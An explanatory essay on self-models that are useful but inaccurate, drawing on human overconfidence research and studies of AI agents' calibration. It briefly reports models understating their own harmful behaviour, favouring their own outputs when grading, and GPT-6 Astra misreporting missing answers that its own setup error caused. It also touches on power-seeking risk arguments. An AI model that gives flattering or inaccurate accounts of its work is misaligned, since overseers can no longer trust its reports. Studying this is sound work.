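# Useful but inaccurate self-models in capable agents

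## What a self-model is, and how it can be useful without being accurate

A self-model is the information an agent holds about itself and uses in choosing what to do. People have self-models, and so do some robots and many of the AI systems that now work through long tasks on their own. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have debated for decades whether the most accurate self-model is the most useful one for people, and the debate now extends to AI.

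A clock that runs ten minutes fast is a simple example of a useful falsehood. Its owner, who is always late, looks at it, hurries and arrives on time, but only while he forgets to correct for the error. In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night and corrects itself later in the day. It would stop working once the owner figured this out. In *experiments with a random clock*, a chronically late blogger describes a way around this problem, which was to set a watch forward by a random amount between zero and ten minutes so that the wearer never knew how much to subtract. Median lateness fell from nine minutes to one. These are one person's records, and the blogger admits that wanting the trick to succeed may have led to extra care about being on time.

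The random watch makes the blogger leave early, as the fast clock does its owner, but without creating a false belief about the time. The blogger knows that the true time lies somewhere in a ten-minute window and leaves early because being late is worse than being early.

The ten-minute error can also be in a person's beliefs about herself instead of in her clock. Suppose Anna believes she needs forty minutes to get ready but actually needs thirty. Her mistake about herself helps her be on time for everything.

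### What a self-model contains

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008), describes a self-model as a system's internal model of itself as a whole, which becomes active whenever the system needs it to control how it interacts with its environment. In people, this happens on waking. Metzinger's main interest is conscious experience, but he allows that parts of a self-model can be unconscious and that a machine can have one.

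Because the definition covers only information that the agent uses, what a chatbot says about itself on request belongs to its self-model only if the same information steers what it does. Information can also steer an agent without appearing in what it says about itself. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) distinguishes the information a system contains, which an outsider could in principle recover from its internal states, from the information available to its self-assessment, which shapes its judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. A language model may contain information about its own errors, and sometimes use it, without taking it into account when judging its own work.

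A self-model has several parts, and each can go wrong separately.

| Part | What it covers | A mistake about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What the agent can do, and how likely it is to succeed | An amateur boxer expects to beat a professional |
| Track record | Its past successes and failures | An investor remembers the winners and forgets the losers |
| Control over outcomes | How far results depend on what it does | A gambler thinks his way of throwing the dice matters |
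| Motives and values | Why it acts, and how it would act under pressure | A manager thinks he promotes on merit and promotes his friends |
| Inner workings | How it reaches its decisions | A chess player thinks she calculates every move and mostly recognizes patterns |
| Identity and situation | What it is, where it is, what it has at hand | An AI agent assumes internet access on a machine that has none |

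Some designers of AI agents now write out such a list. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes an agent whose self-model has eleven entries, including its lineage, its goals, its estimates of its own competence, the limits of its knowledge, its tools and its history. The agent consults the list before it acts and afterwards changes it only on documented evidence. It does not treat an entry as credible merely because the language model generated it.

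A self-model can be accurate in some parts and inaccurate in others. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found AI agents that succeeded on 22 percent of their tasks but predicted 77 percent. Such an agent may be entirely right about its situation, including which files it is working with, and badly wrong about its ability. A model's view of its own ability can also be partly right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models from three families on 1,140 Python programming tasks, with each model estimating beforehand its chance of solving each one. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most could still tell better than chance which tasks they would solve and which they would fail.

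Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve language-model configurations to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pushback, lie under pressure or misuse a tool, and then measured what they did. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behavior, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is no relation. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But when the same models saw the same questions and were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their own behavior at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The only reliable effect of asking about "you" was that the models reported less harmful behavior than they ascribed to a generic agent. Their self-predictions seem to come from a flattering version of a rough picture of AI assistants, rather than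 from a picture of themselves.

Inner workings may be the hardest thing for a self-model to get right. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey planted representations of known concepts inside models and then asked them about their own states. The most capable models succeeded on about 20 percent of trials under the most favorable conditions.

### Accuracy and function

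A self-model is accurate if its claims about the agent are true at the level of detail at which they are made. It is functional if it improves the agent's results, whether or not it is accurate. The second definition needs a measure of results. McKay and Dennett warn against confusing a person's happiness with the number of descendants they leave, since natural selection works on descendants and a comforting belief may not increase their number. For an AI agent, the measure might be tasks solved or customers who return.

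Accuracy and function can combine in four ways.

Metzinger describes a four-legged robot called Starfish whose self-model is both accurate and useful. The robot starts without a model of its own shape. It makes a random movement, records the sensor readings, and generates fifteen candidate models of its body that would explain them. Then it picks the movement for which the candidates' predictions differ most, performs it, and improves the candidates with the new data. When they converge, it uses the best one to plan how to walk. After researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and learned to limp.

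People with Anton's syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, but they deny that they are blind. Their self-model is false and harms them, because a person who thinks he can see has no reason to ask for help getting around.

Accuracy can also fail to help. A nervous speaker who knows, correctly, that she blushes may watch for the blush and lose her thread.

The most important case here is a false self-model that helps the agent. Dennett gives the example of a beast that must judge which rivals it can beat. He argues that it does well to believe it cannot beat certain rivals that it could in fact beat. Sorting the close cases takes effort, and underestimating itself a little protects the beast against a bad day or a lucky blow.

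A healthy mind can produce false beliefs about the self that aren't useful. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in the same rhythm, and the person comes to feel that the rubber hand is her own. When asked to point to her hidden hand, she points too far toward the rubber one. Her brain is working normally, but the error doesn't benefit her. McKay and Dennett distinguish false beliefs caused by a breakdown from those produced by normal operation, and they treat most of the second group as tolerable side effects. They then look for false beliefs that are beneficial in themselves. After considering delusions, religious belief and several other candidates, they accept only positive illusions, which are mildly too favorable beliefs about one's own qualities, control or future.

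### Simplification and error

Leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. The London Underground map straightens the lines and evens out the spacing between stations. Zhan Guo's *Mind the Map!* (2010), a study of the map's effect on passengers, reports a test in which the map captured only about four percent of the variation in the stations' real spatial relationships. The map simplifies the geography, but it accurately shows which lines connect which stations.

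The London Underground map misleads passengers who use it to judge distance. It shows Notting Hill Gate west of Paddington, although the station is actually to the south. Guo used passenger data from 1998 to 2005 to estimate how people chose between paths through the network. *Mind the map!* (2011), the published version of the study, reports that a given percentage change in distance on the map affected those choices twice as much as the same percentage change in real travel time. This held even for the most experienced passengers, many of whom took the path that looked shorter.

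A transit map can serve a passenger who counts stations and mislead one who measures distances on it, so whether it misleads depends on what the user relies on it for. A self-model is part of the agent that uses it, which gives a workable test: the self-model's claims are those the agent acts on. Someone who thinks "I decided to stand up" leaves out the activity of many nerve cells but isn't mistaken. Someone who thinks "I'm good with money" has a harmless summary until she relies on it to trade currency options. It then includes a claim about her skill at trading them, which may well be false.

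### Selection pressure and the accurate counterpart

A false self-model that helps an agent might spread through selection pressure, which is any process that keeps or copies some agents and not others according to their results. Natural selection is the familiar example, and training, product choice and market competition do the same to AI systems. Selection can spread a trait only if agents with the trait do better and their successors inherit it.

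Either condition can fail. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) examined an evolutionary search, in which language models propose candidate solutions and a program keeps some of them as parents for the next round. On one target, keeping the best candidates solved all five runs, while keeping candidates at random solved one. But the study found no sign that selection favored candidates with more accurate self-reports, or that accuracy passed from parent to offspring. A false self-description can therefore survive in such a system without being useful. A trait that selection did favor may also not help now. McKay and Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, define a trait's function by its history of selection. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is doing what selection shaped it to do, even though this seriously harms the patient.

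Selection can produce false beliefs. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated 500 agents, each of which played the Prisoner's Dilemma with three neighbors. A player always gains by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The true payoffs determined which agents reproduced, but each agent acted on inherited beliefs about the payoffs. When the benefit of cooperation was a little over four times its cost, most agents evolved to believe that cooperating was the only sensible choice, and none evolved correct beliefs. When the benefit was only about twice the cost, most evolved roughly correct beliefs. These agents were wrong about the game, not about themselves, so the result shows only that selection can maintain a useful false belief and that harsher conditions can remove it.

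It also leaves open whether the falsehood was necessary, since an agent that knew the true payoffs and liked to cooperate would have behaved the same way. This suggests that when an error is claimed to be useful, the agent should be compared with its accurate counterpart, an imagined agent with the same abilities, correct beliefs about itself, and decision rules adjusted to those beliefs. For example, Anna's accurate counterpart knows that she needs thirty minutes but still starts forty minutes ahead.

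An overconfident agent can do better than an accurate one when both use a decision rule that doesn't fit the stakes. Suppose an attempt at a task uses 1 unit of some resource and success returns 4, so an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 0.25. Both agents, however, attempt only tasks they think they will more likely than not achieve. The overconfident agent adds 0.2 to every estimate of its chances, so it attempts every task on which its true chance exceeds 0.3, while the accurate agent attempts only tasks above 0.5. On a task with a true chance of 0.4, the overconfident agent gains 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 0.6 on average and the accurate agent gains nothing. If the accurate agent instead attempts every task above 0.25, it gains the same 0.6, plus small gains on tasks between 0.25 and 0.3 that the overconfident agent skips.

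McKay and Dennett argue that many supposed cases of useful error need not involve a false belief. People who look both ways before crossing a road they are almost sure is empty need only the true belief that a car might be coming. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, similarly distinguish biased beliefs, which they say can be optimal, from biased behavior, which they say is suboptimal. So an agent's good results with a skewed belief do not show that it would have done worse with a correct one.

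An accurate self-model may be less useful than an inaccurate one when the agent's belief about itself changes its performance, when others can read that belief and respond to it, or when the agent cannot change the rule it follows.

### Why this bears on AI risk

A common argument about AI risk assumes that very capable planners will need good models of themselves and their circumstances. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on systems with "strategic awareness", which plan using models that represent the effects of gaining and keeping power with reasonable accuracy. He expects people to build such systems chiefly because these models are useful. The models must partly represent the planner itself, since one of his test questions is what would happen if the system had more computing power. *Blind Spots* (2026) gives a more everyday reason for self-knowledge,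 because an agent must estimate its chance of success to decide how hard to try and when to pass a task to a stronger model. All the models in that study overestimated their chances, the best by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks. If some false self-models are useful, capability does not guarantee self-knowledge, so arguments that infer one from the other need a further premise. Carlsmith himself thinks people have a poor track record when they predict that AI will need whatever abilities humans use for a task.

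Anyone judging a particular agent, human or artificial, can take the questions in this order:

1. Is the self-model wrong, at the level of detail on which the agent relies?
2. Does the error itself help, or does it only accompany something else that does?
3. Would the accurate counterpart do as well?
4. Does selection favor the error?
5. Which claims about AI risk change if it does?

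## How to tell whether an agent's self-model is inaccurate

Anna thinks she needs forty minutes to get ready, but thirty would do. A flatmate can easily detect this error by noting her guess every evening, timing her every morning and comparing the two after a month. The same procedure works for other agents. An evaluator picks one part of the self-model, such as ability at a certain kind of task, and finds a criterion for it that doesn't depend on the agent's word, such as a stopwatch or a set of tests the agent can't see. The agent states its belief before each attempt, and the evaluator compares beliefs with outcomes over enough attempts for luck to even out.

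A test of an agent's self-model has to separate the agent's mistakes about itself from its mistakes about the task. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent some tasks that nobody could complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent that gives itself a 90 percent chance of success on that task is wrong about the records, but it may still be right about how good it is at recovering them.

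It matters when an agent predicts its success, because once it has done the work, it is judging that work rather than its own ability. Reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, can solve a short task in that working while they are supposedly still estimating their chances. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut switched off the hidden working for their short tasks to prevent this.

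A single failure doesn't refute an agent's forecast that it has an 88 percent chance of solving a task, so testing the forecast takes repeated attempts. *Blind Spots* had each model try every task 32 times. On one task, GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, and Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a personal computer, both put their chances at 88 percent. GLM-5.2 solved the task 81 percent of the time (26 of 32 attempts), close to its forecast, but Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

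### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three mistakes that researchers, like everyone else, had been calling "overconfidence". Overestimation means believing you did, or will do, better than is true, as when a student thinks she got five answers out of ten right but got three. Overplacement means believing you rank higher than you do, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers test for it by asking a question, such as how long the Nile is, and having people give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time.

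About 64 percent of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted examined overestimation, the kind of overconfidence that matters most when an agent has to decide whether to attempt something. Many of those studies can't separate it from overprecision. A participant says whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure she is of her answer. If she is too sure, she has overrated both her performance and the precision of her knowledge. Asking her how many questions in a whole set she got right helps separate the two. Most studies of AI agents collect a probability for each task, so they have the same problem.

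A person can also be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own results but believe they did worse than others. In one study, participants on average gave themselves a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their results but believe they did better than others.

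Moore and Healy explain this without assuming any vanity. After a quiz, a person has a rough feeling for how she did and a prior expectation of how quizzes usually go. A sensible estimate mixes the two:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × feeling

The weight w on her prior expectation lies between 0 and 1 and grows as her feeling becomes less reliable. It is larger when she estimates other people's scores, because she knows less about their results than about her own. Suppose she expects everyone to score 5 out of 10 on any quiz, and w is 0.3 for herself and 0.6 for others. If the quiz is easy, everyone scores 9, and her feeling is correct, she estimates 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.8 for herself and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6 for the others. She underestimates her score and overplaces herself. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, she estimates 2.2 for herself and 3.4 for the others,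 so she overestimates her score and underplaces herself. She makes these errors even though her reasoning is the best she can do with what she knows.

People tend to test AI agents on hard tasks, and an agent whose expectations come from easier work will overestimate itself on these tasks even if it has no general tendency to do so. *Blind Spots* shows a small effect of this kind. All three of its models lowered their forecasts on the harder set of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overestimates grew by two to three points. This effect can't fully explain the overestimates, though. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 solved about 73 percent of its attempts and forecast about 86 percent. If it were only combining a prior expectation with good evidence, that expectation would have to be above 86 percent, and a model that starts out expecting to succeed that often is already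 overconfident.

### Why most people can rate themselves above average

In an often-cited study of overplacement, Svenson (1981) asked people in a room to compare their driving with that of the others. Of the Swedish participants, 77 percent rated themselves safer than the median driver and 69 percent rated themselves more skillful. At most half of them can be above the median, so many seem to be wrong about themselves.

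Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that this doesn't follow. Rational people can produce the same figures, because nobody knows exactly how good a driver she is and a rating reduces her uncertainty to a single answer. Their earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), gives an example with 300 drivers. In a year, 100 bad drivers each have an 80 percent chance of causing an accident, 100 middling drivers have a 40 percent chance, and 100 good drivers never cause any. At first nobody knows which type she is. After a year, 20 bad drivers, 60 middling drivers and all 100 good drivers have a clean record. Each of these 180 people can work out that her chance of being a good driver is 100 in 180, and that her expected accident rate is 22 percent, against 40 percent for drivers as a whole. So everyone with a clean record, 60 percent of the population, can rationally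 rate herself above average.

Rational people's beliefs must average out to the truth. In the example, the 300 drivers on average put a one-third chance on being good. If people who place themselves in the top tenth mean that they think it at least 50 percent likely, then at most a fifth of a rational population can do so, because a fifth of the people times a one-half chance accounts for the whole tenth. If 40 percent do it, some of them are overconfident. For the top half, the same calculation gives a limit of 100 percent, so a majority placing themselves above the median does not prove overconfidence.

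Some overplacement remains under this stricter standard. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) reports two experiments on easy quizzes, with results that a rational population with a good understanding of the quizzes could not have produced. The 2015 published version limits this conclusion to people who care only about money, so some of the effect might come from people simply liking to bet on themselves. The effect is probably real on easy tasks, but much smaller than the famous surveys suggest.

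Ranking is a roundabout way to catch an error. When someone can measure what an agent achieves, as with most AI agents, they can compare its self-model with its results.

### Calibration and discrimination

When an agent states its probability of solving each task, its calibration and discrimination can be judged separately. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that it solves about 70 percent of the tasks it rates at 70 percent. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail.

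For N tasks, let pᵢ be the stated chance of success on task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Four measures are common:

- Overestimation is the average of pᵢ minus the average of yᵢ.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) puts tasks with similar forecasts into groups. In each group it takes the gap between average forecast and success rate, ignoring the sign, and it averages the gaps over all tasks: ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |average forecast − success rate|, where n_g is the number of tasks in group g.
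- The Brier score is the average squared miss, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². Lower is better.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and solve 50. Agent A estimates its chance of success at 80 percent on every task. Agent B estimates 95 percent on the 50 it solves and 65 percent on the 50 it fails.

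| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 80% | 80% |
| Overestimation | 30 points | 30 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Suppose agents A and B each succeed on half their tasks. A predicts an 80 percent chance of success on every task, while B predicts 95 percent on the tasks it completes and 65 percent on the ones it fails. Both overestimate themselves by 30 points on average, but only B's predictions distinguish the tasks it can do from those it can't. Anyone who has seen B's record can read 95 as success and 65 as failure, and will never be wrong. Lowering A's prediction to 50 percent would make it perfectly calibrated but would still give no hint about which tasks to assign it. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranks A ahead of B because it heavily penalizes B for predicting 65 percent on tasks it always fails.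 A reader who sees only a calibration score can easily pick the wrong agent.

The Brier score responds to both abilities. On the easier tasks in *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, the best of the three models. It would have done slightly better by predicting its actual success rate, 73 percent, for every task. That constant prediction would have scored 0.20 or better, since 0.73 × 0.27 is about 0.20.

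An agent's confidence can become more accurate on average without the agent getting better at telling which attempts will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that lowered an agent's average stated confidence from 47.5 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. Its true success rate, counted per step, was 5.7 percent. ECE and the Brier score both improved, but much of the gain came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. The study tests whether the agent can distinguish successes from failures by measuring AUROC and checking whether the attempts it rated highest went better.

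### What overconfidence costs

Barkan and his colleagues measured how accurately models estimate their overall success and how well they distinguish the tasks they will solve from those they won't, and then examined the consequences of the errors. In their first experiment, on Python problems, every model overestimated itself despite a warning that failure later would be "a very costly mistake". Among the Claude models, overestimation fell steadily as general capability rose. Their ability to distinguish between tasks seemed to improve too, though most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either direction, so greater capability did not reliably come with more accurate self-assessment.

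The second experiment offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the outcome of any contract it took. Barkan and his colleagues drew on 271 tasks that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed, swapping a few tasks for two models that came out later. They ran all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were solvable overall. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect self-knowledge would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

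GPT-4.1 hardly changed. It still expected to succeed at most tasks while failing half of them, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it saw, which is the right proportion. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also did much better by the end, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet model. After all nine contracts, every model's average forecast of success was still above 50 percent.

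Let t be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and f the share of unsolvable contracts it accepts. Half of the contracts are solvable, so the average profit per contract is (t − f) / 2. If t and f fall by the same amount, profit doesn't change. Sonnet 3.5 earned more because the contracts it stopped taking were mostly ones it would have failed. Its AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, so it could already tell the two kinds apart at the start, but overconfidence had kept it from using that ability.

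The cost of overconfidence therefore depends on what else the agent knows. Suppose agents A and B are each offered 100 contracts in the same market. Both estimate a better than even chance of success on every task, so they accept every contract and earn nothing. If B learned how far to discount its forecasts, it would accept only the tasks it rates at 95 percent and earn $50. A would still earn nothing after the same correction, because its true chance of success is 50 percent, and at those odds the contracts break even on average.

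If failure now costs $2, an attempt is worth making only when the chance of success is above two in three. A, which puts its chance at 80 percent, still attempts every task and loses $50. With an accurate estimate of 50 percent, it would have declined them all. B declines the tasks it rates at 65 percent, just below the threshold, and earns its $50 although its self-model is no more accurate than before. An error in confidence does damage only when it changes whether the agent attempts a task, and the threshold for attempting depends on the stakes.

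### Confidence during and after longer work

Much of what agents now do is long, multi-step work, which short coding problems leave out. An agent's forecast might improve during a long task as it finds out how the work is going. Barkan and his colleagues tested this in their third experiment on 499 software repairs, with up to 70 actions for each. After every action, the model estimated its chance of success.

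Most of the ten models did not get better at predicting their own success as they worked through a task. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. Four of the ten distinguished successes from failures clearly better at the end than at the first step. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first helped them distinguish successes from failures. But their confidence also kept rising, more slowly, on tasks they would fail, and this wiped out the gain. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than models without it.

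Kaddour and colleagues got a different result by asking a second copy of the same model to judge the work. The judge could read the files but not run them, and it gave its estimate before the work began, partway through, or after the repair was finished. For finished repairs, judges built on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated that 73 percent were correct, but 35 percent were. Judges built on Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 percent, and 27 percent were correct.

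Partway through a repair, the Claude judges' confidence fell instead of rising. Three-quarters of the way through, they put the average chance of success at 17 percent, below the true 27 percent. When shown a finished repair, they raised it to 61 percent. Their doubt partway through was nearly useless as a signal, because it grew about as much on repairs that would succeed as on those that would fail. The two studies don't contradict each other, since an agent reporting on its own progress is in a different position from a copy reading its work. But the same model can be too pessimistic at one point and too optimistic at another about the same kind of work, so it makes little sense to cite a model's confidence without saying when and how it was asked.

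The wording of the question also matters. When Kaddour and colleagues told the judges to look for bugs before giving an estimate, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence dropped almost equally on bad repairs (12 points) and good ones (11 points), and a simple statistical correction of its original forecasts would have calibrated them far better. Claude's confidence dropped by 16 points on bad repairs and 8 on good ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 18 and 5. The search for bugs seems to have helped those two models tell bad repairs from good ones, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

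GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude were slightly better at predicting which repairs would succeed before the work began than after seeing the finished repair, even though they had more information afterward. The differences are small enough to be chance, but one case suggests a mechanism. A judge that had seen only the task correctly identified the main risk and estimated a 45 percent chance of success. A judge that had seen the repair found it sensible and estimated 82 percent, but the repair failed. Seeing the finished repair may have raised the estimate because the work looked right.

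Kaddour and colleagues found that self-preference does not explain why agents overrate repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those of other models, while Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, but both overrated the repairs regardless of which model made them. Self-preference is still a separate flaw in an agent's view of its record, and greater capability doesn't seem to remove it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased toward their own output, and sometimes more.

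Newer models still make mistakes on realistic work, and they can misinterpret those mistakes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities, though its own setup mistake had caused them. Asking GPT-6 Astra to forecast its success would not have caught this error, because it knew the result but misjudged its own part in it.

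### Whether the stated number guides the action

Almost all of this evidence consists of numbers that models stated when asked. These numbers reveal an agent's self-model only if the same beliefs guide its actions. An agent might state one number and act on another, as people often do when they say they are certain to win but decline to bet on it.

Barkan and his colleagues checked for this in the contract experiment. If a model acts on the chance it states, it should accept every contract whose stated chance is above some cut-off and none below it. They let the cut-off vary with the model's winnings so far, and found that it accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions. They also used the cut-offs to estimate how much each model seemed to value another dollar. All the models appeared risk averse, meaning they wanted a better than even chance of winning before taking a bet with equal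 gains and losses. The researchers conclude that the models choose roughly as a rational agent would if it believed its own forecasts, and that their mistakes come from the forecasts.

That is good evidence that the likelihood and the decision go together, but it doesn't show which leads to the other. The models had to write the likelihood and then the decision on the same line, and a model that has just written "80%" may write "YES" to be consistent. Asking for the two in separate conversations would have ruled this out.

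The apparent risk aversion could also come from inflated forecasts. Suppose a model always states odds 20 points higher than it believes, and accepts any contract it believes it has a better than even chance of completing. It will accept only contracts for which it states odds above 70 percent, just like a cautious model that states its beliefs sincerely and requires odds above 70 percent. If the stated odds are 20 points too high, the first model has an accurate self-model but overstates its odds, while the second has an inaccurate self-model and a cautious rule that partly compensates. Sonnet 3.5 ended up accepting the right share of contracts while still forecasting too much success, so it could be either.

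An experimenter could tell a cautious model from a boastful one by offering the same bets on something with known odds, such as a draw from a jar of colored balls. A cautious model would also turn down draws only slightly better than even, while a boastful one would accept them and hold back only on bets about its own work. Varying the stakes would then show how likely the model thinks it is to succeed. A risk-neutral agent that will attempt a task for $1 against a loss of $1, but not against a loss of $3, is acting as if its chance of success is between 50 and 75 percent, whatever number it states.

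On longer tasks, an agent can also fail to act on what it believes. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 the 64 impossible tasks in their tuning set, it identified the obstacle in 54 of them (84 percent) but responded properly in only 26 (41 percent). Some of the difference comes from strict scoring, because a proper response meant inventing no result, deciding on its own to stop and giving the right reason. Still, the agent often knew that it could not do the task and carried on. Changing only the software around the model, including its prompts and its rules for stopping, raised proper responses on these tasks from 45 to 94 percent. Since the model itself stayed the same, the improvement came from the agent acting more often on what it knew. A similar change for a set of customer-service tasks brought no gain on tasks the agent had not seen before.

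In other cases, the model may contain the information without using it in its judgments about itself. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared predictions of whether an agent had completed a task, some based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and others on the activity inside its network. The predictions based on internal activity were the best in all nine combinations of model and environment. Researchers with access to the network can therefore predict an agent's success better than they could from its output alone.

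## Whether people benefit from overrating themselves

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists treated an accurate view of oneself as part of mental health. Marie Jahoda, who reviewed the field in the 1950s, wrote that healthy people can take in unwelcome facts without distorting them to fit their wishes. Taylor and Brown (1988) argued instead, in *Illusion and Well-Being*, that most people hold flattering and mistaken views of themselves and benefit from them. People could hold such views without being better off, so each claim needs its own evidence.

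### The case for positive illusions

Taylor and Brown described three positive illusions. First, people think too well of themselves. They recall successes better than failures, and they treat their weak points as common and unimportant. Second, people overrate their control over events. For example, they act as if they influence a dice roll more when they throw the dice themselves. Third, people are too optimistic about their futures. Most think they are more likely than their peers to like their first job or have a gifted child, and less likely to fall ill or have a car accident.

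Some of this evidence is weaker than it looked in 1988. Taylor and Brown reasoned that most people can't be better than average, so a majority who think they are must be under an illusion. Benoît and Dubra's example of the 300 drivers shows that such a majority can arise even in a rational population. The better evidence comes from comparing a belief with a known fact. In some experiments, people remembered doing better on a task than they had done, and in others they claimed influence over outcomes that depended on chance.

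Most definitions of mental health included an accurate self-view, which would have settled in advance whether illusions help. Taylor and Brown therefore dropped that criterion and kept three others: being happy, caring about other people, and doing productive and creative work. Happy people reported higher opinions of themselves, a stronger sense of control and brighter expectations. People who thought well of their abilities worked longer and harder, and because persistence often leads to success, Taylor and Brown suggested that an illusion can partly make itself true. Someone who overrates her chances tries more often, and although some attempts fail, she ends up ahead of someone who gives up. Evolutionary models of overconfidence use a similar argument with explicit prizes and losses.

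Taylor and Brown admitted that the link between illusions and happiness was mostly a correlation, and that people sometimes persist at tasks nobody could finish. A bigger problem is that much of their evidence on the benefits concerned people with high opinions of themselves, and the studies had not checked whether those opinions were false or deserved.

### Colvin and Block's objections

In *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health*, Colvin and Block (1994) reviewed the evidence for each illusion, then newer studies, and concluded that the benefit "remains unproven".

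They argued that many of the supposed illusions may be accurate beliefs. Students at elite universities, who took part in many of the experiments, are better than most people at some things. People also choose their own standards. A patient driver who thinks good driving means patience may be right that she drives better than average, and so may a driver with quick reactions who thinks it means quick reactions.

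Colvin and Block also doubted that depressed people see themselves accurately, as Taylor and Brown had suggested. Some studies had found that they do, but others found that they judge themselves too harshly. Colvin and Block criticized how Taylor and Brown measured mental health as well. If a questionnaire counts a good opinion of oneself as a sign of health, people with good opinions of themselves will score as healthy whether or not those opinions benefit them.

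Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that students also rate themselves above other students at their own university, and that attending a good university doesn't give students a reason to think they are unusually kind or sincere. They agreed that the evidence on depression was mixed but said their argument didn't depend on it. They argued that accuracy can't be necessary for mental health because most healthy people have a positively biased view of themselves.

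That argument works, but it doesn't show that illusions help. Most healthy adults also catch colds.

Taylor and Brown cited people under severe strain as evidence of a benefit. In one 1992 study, men who knew they had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they didn't have HIV, which suggests that some of the infected men's optimism was unfounded. The more optimistic infected men also avoided their problems less and took better care of their health. But a man who takes care of his health has some reason to be hopeful, so the good habits may have led to the optimism.

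Taylor and Brown also limited their thesis to mild illusions about things people can partly control. A patient who overrates her control over her symptoms may cope better, but they did not expect this of one who believes she can cure a fatal disease. They cited 1989 experiments by Gollwitzer and Kinney, in which people still making a decision showed modest illusions and people carrying one out showed much larger ones. If that holds generally, people see themselves most accurately when they are choosing what to attempt. Surveys of people who aren't choosing anything would then overstate how inaccurate self-models are during decisions, when accuracy matters most.

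Block and Colvin (1994) wrote in a one-page reply, also titled *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, that the two interpretations "cannot be reconciled", and they urged readers to study both.

### A high opinion and an inflated opinion

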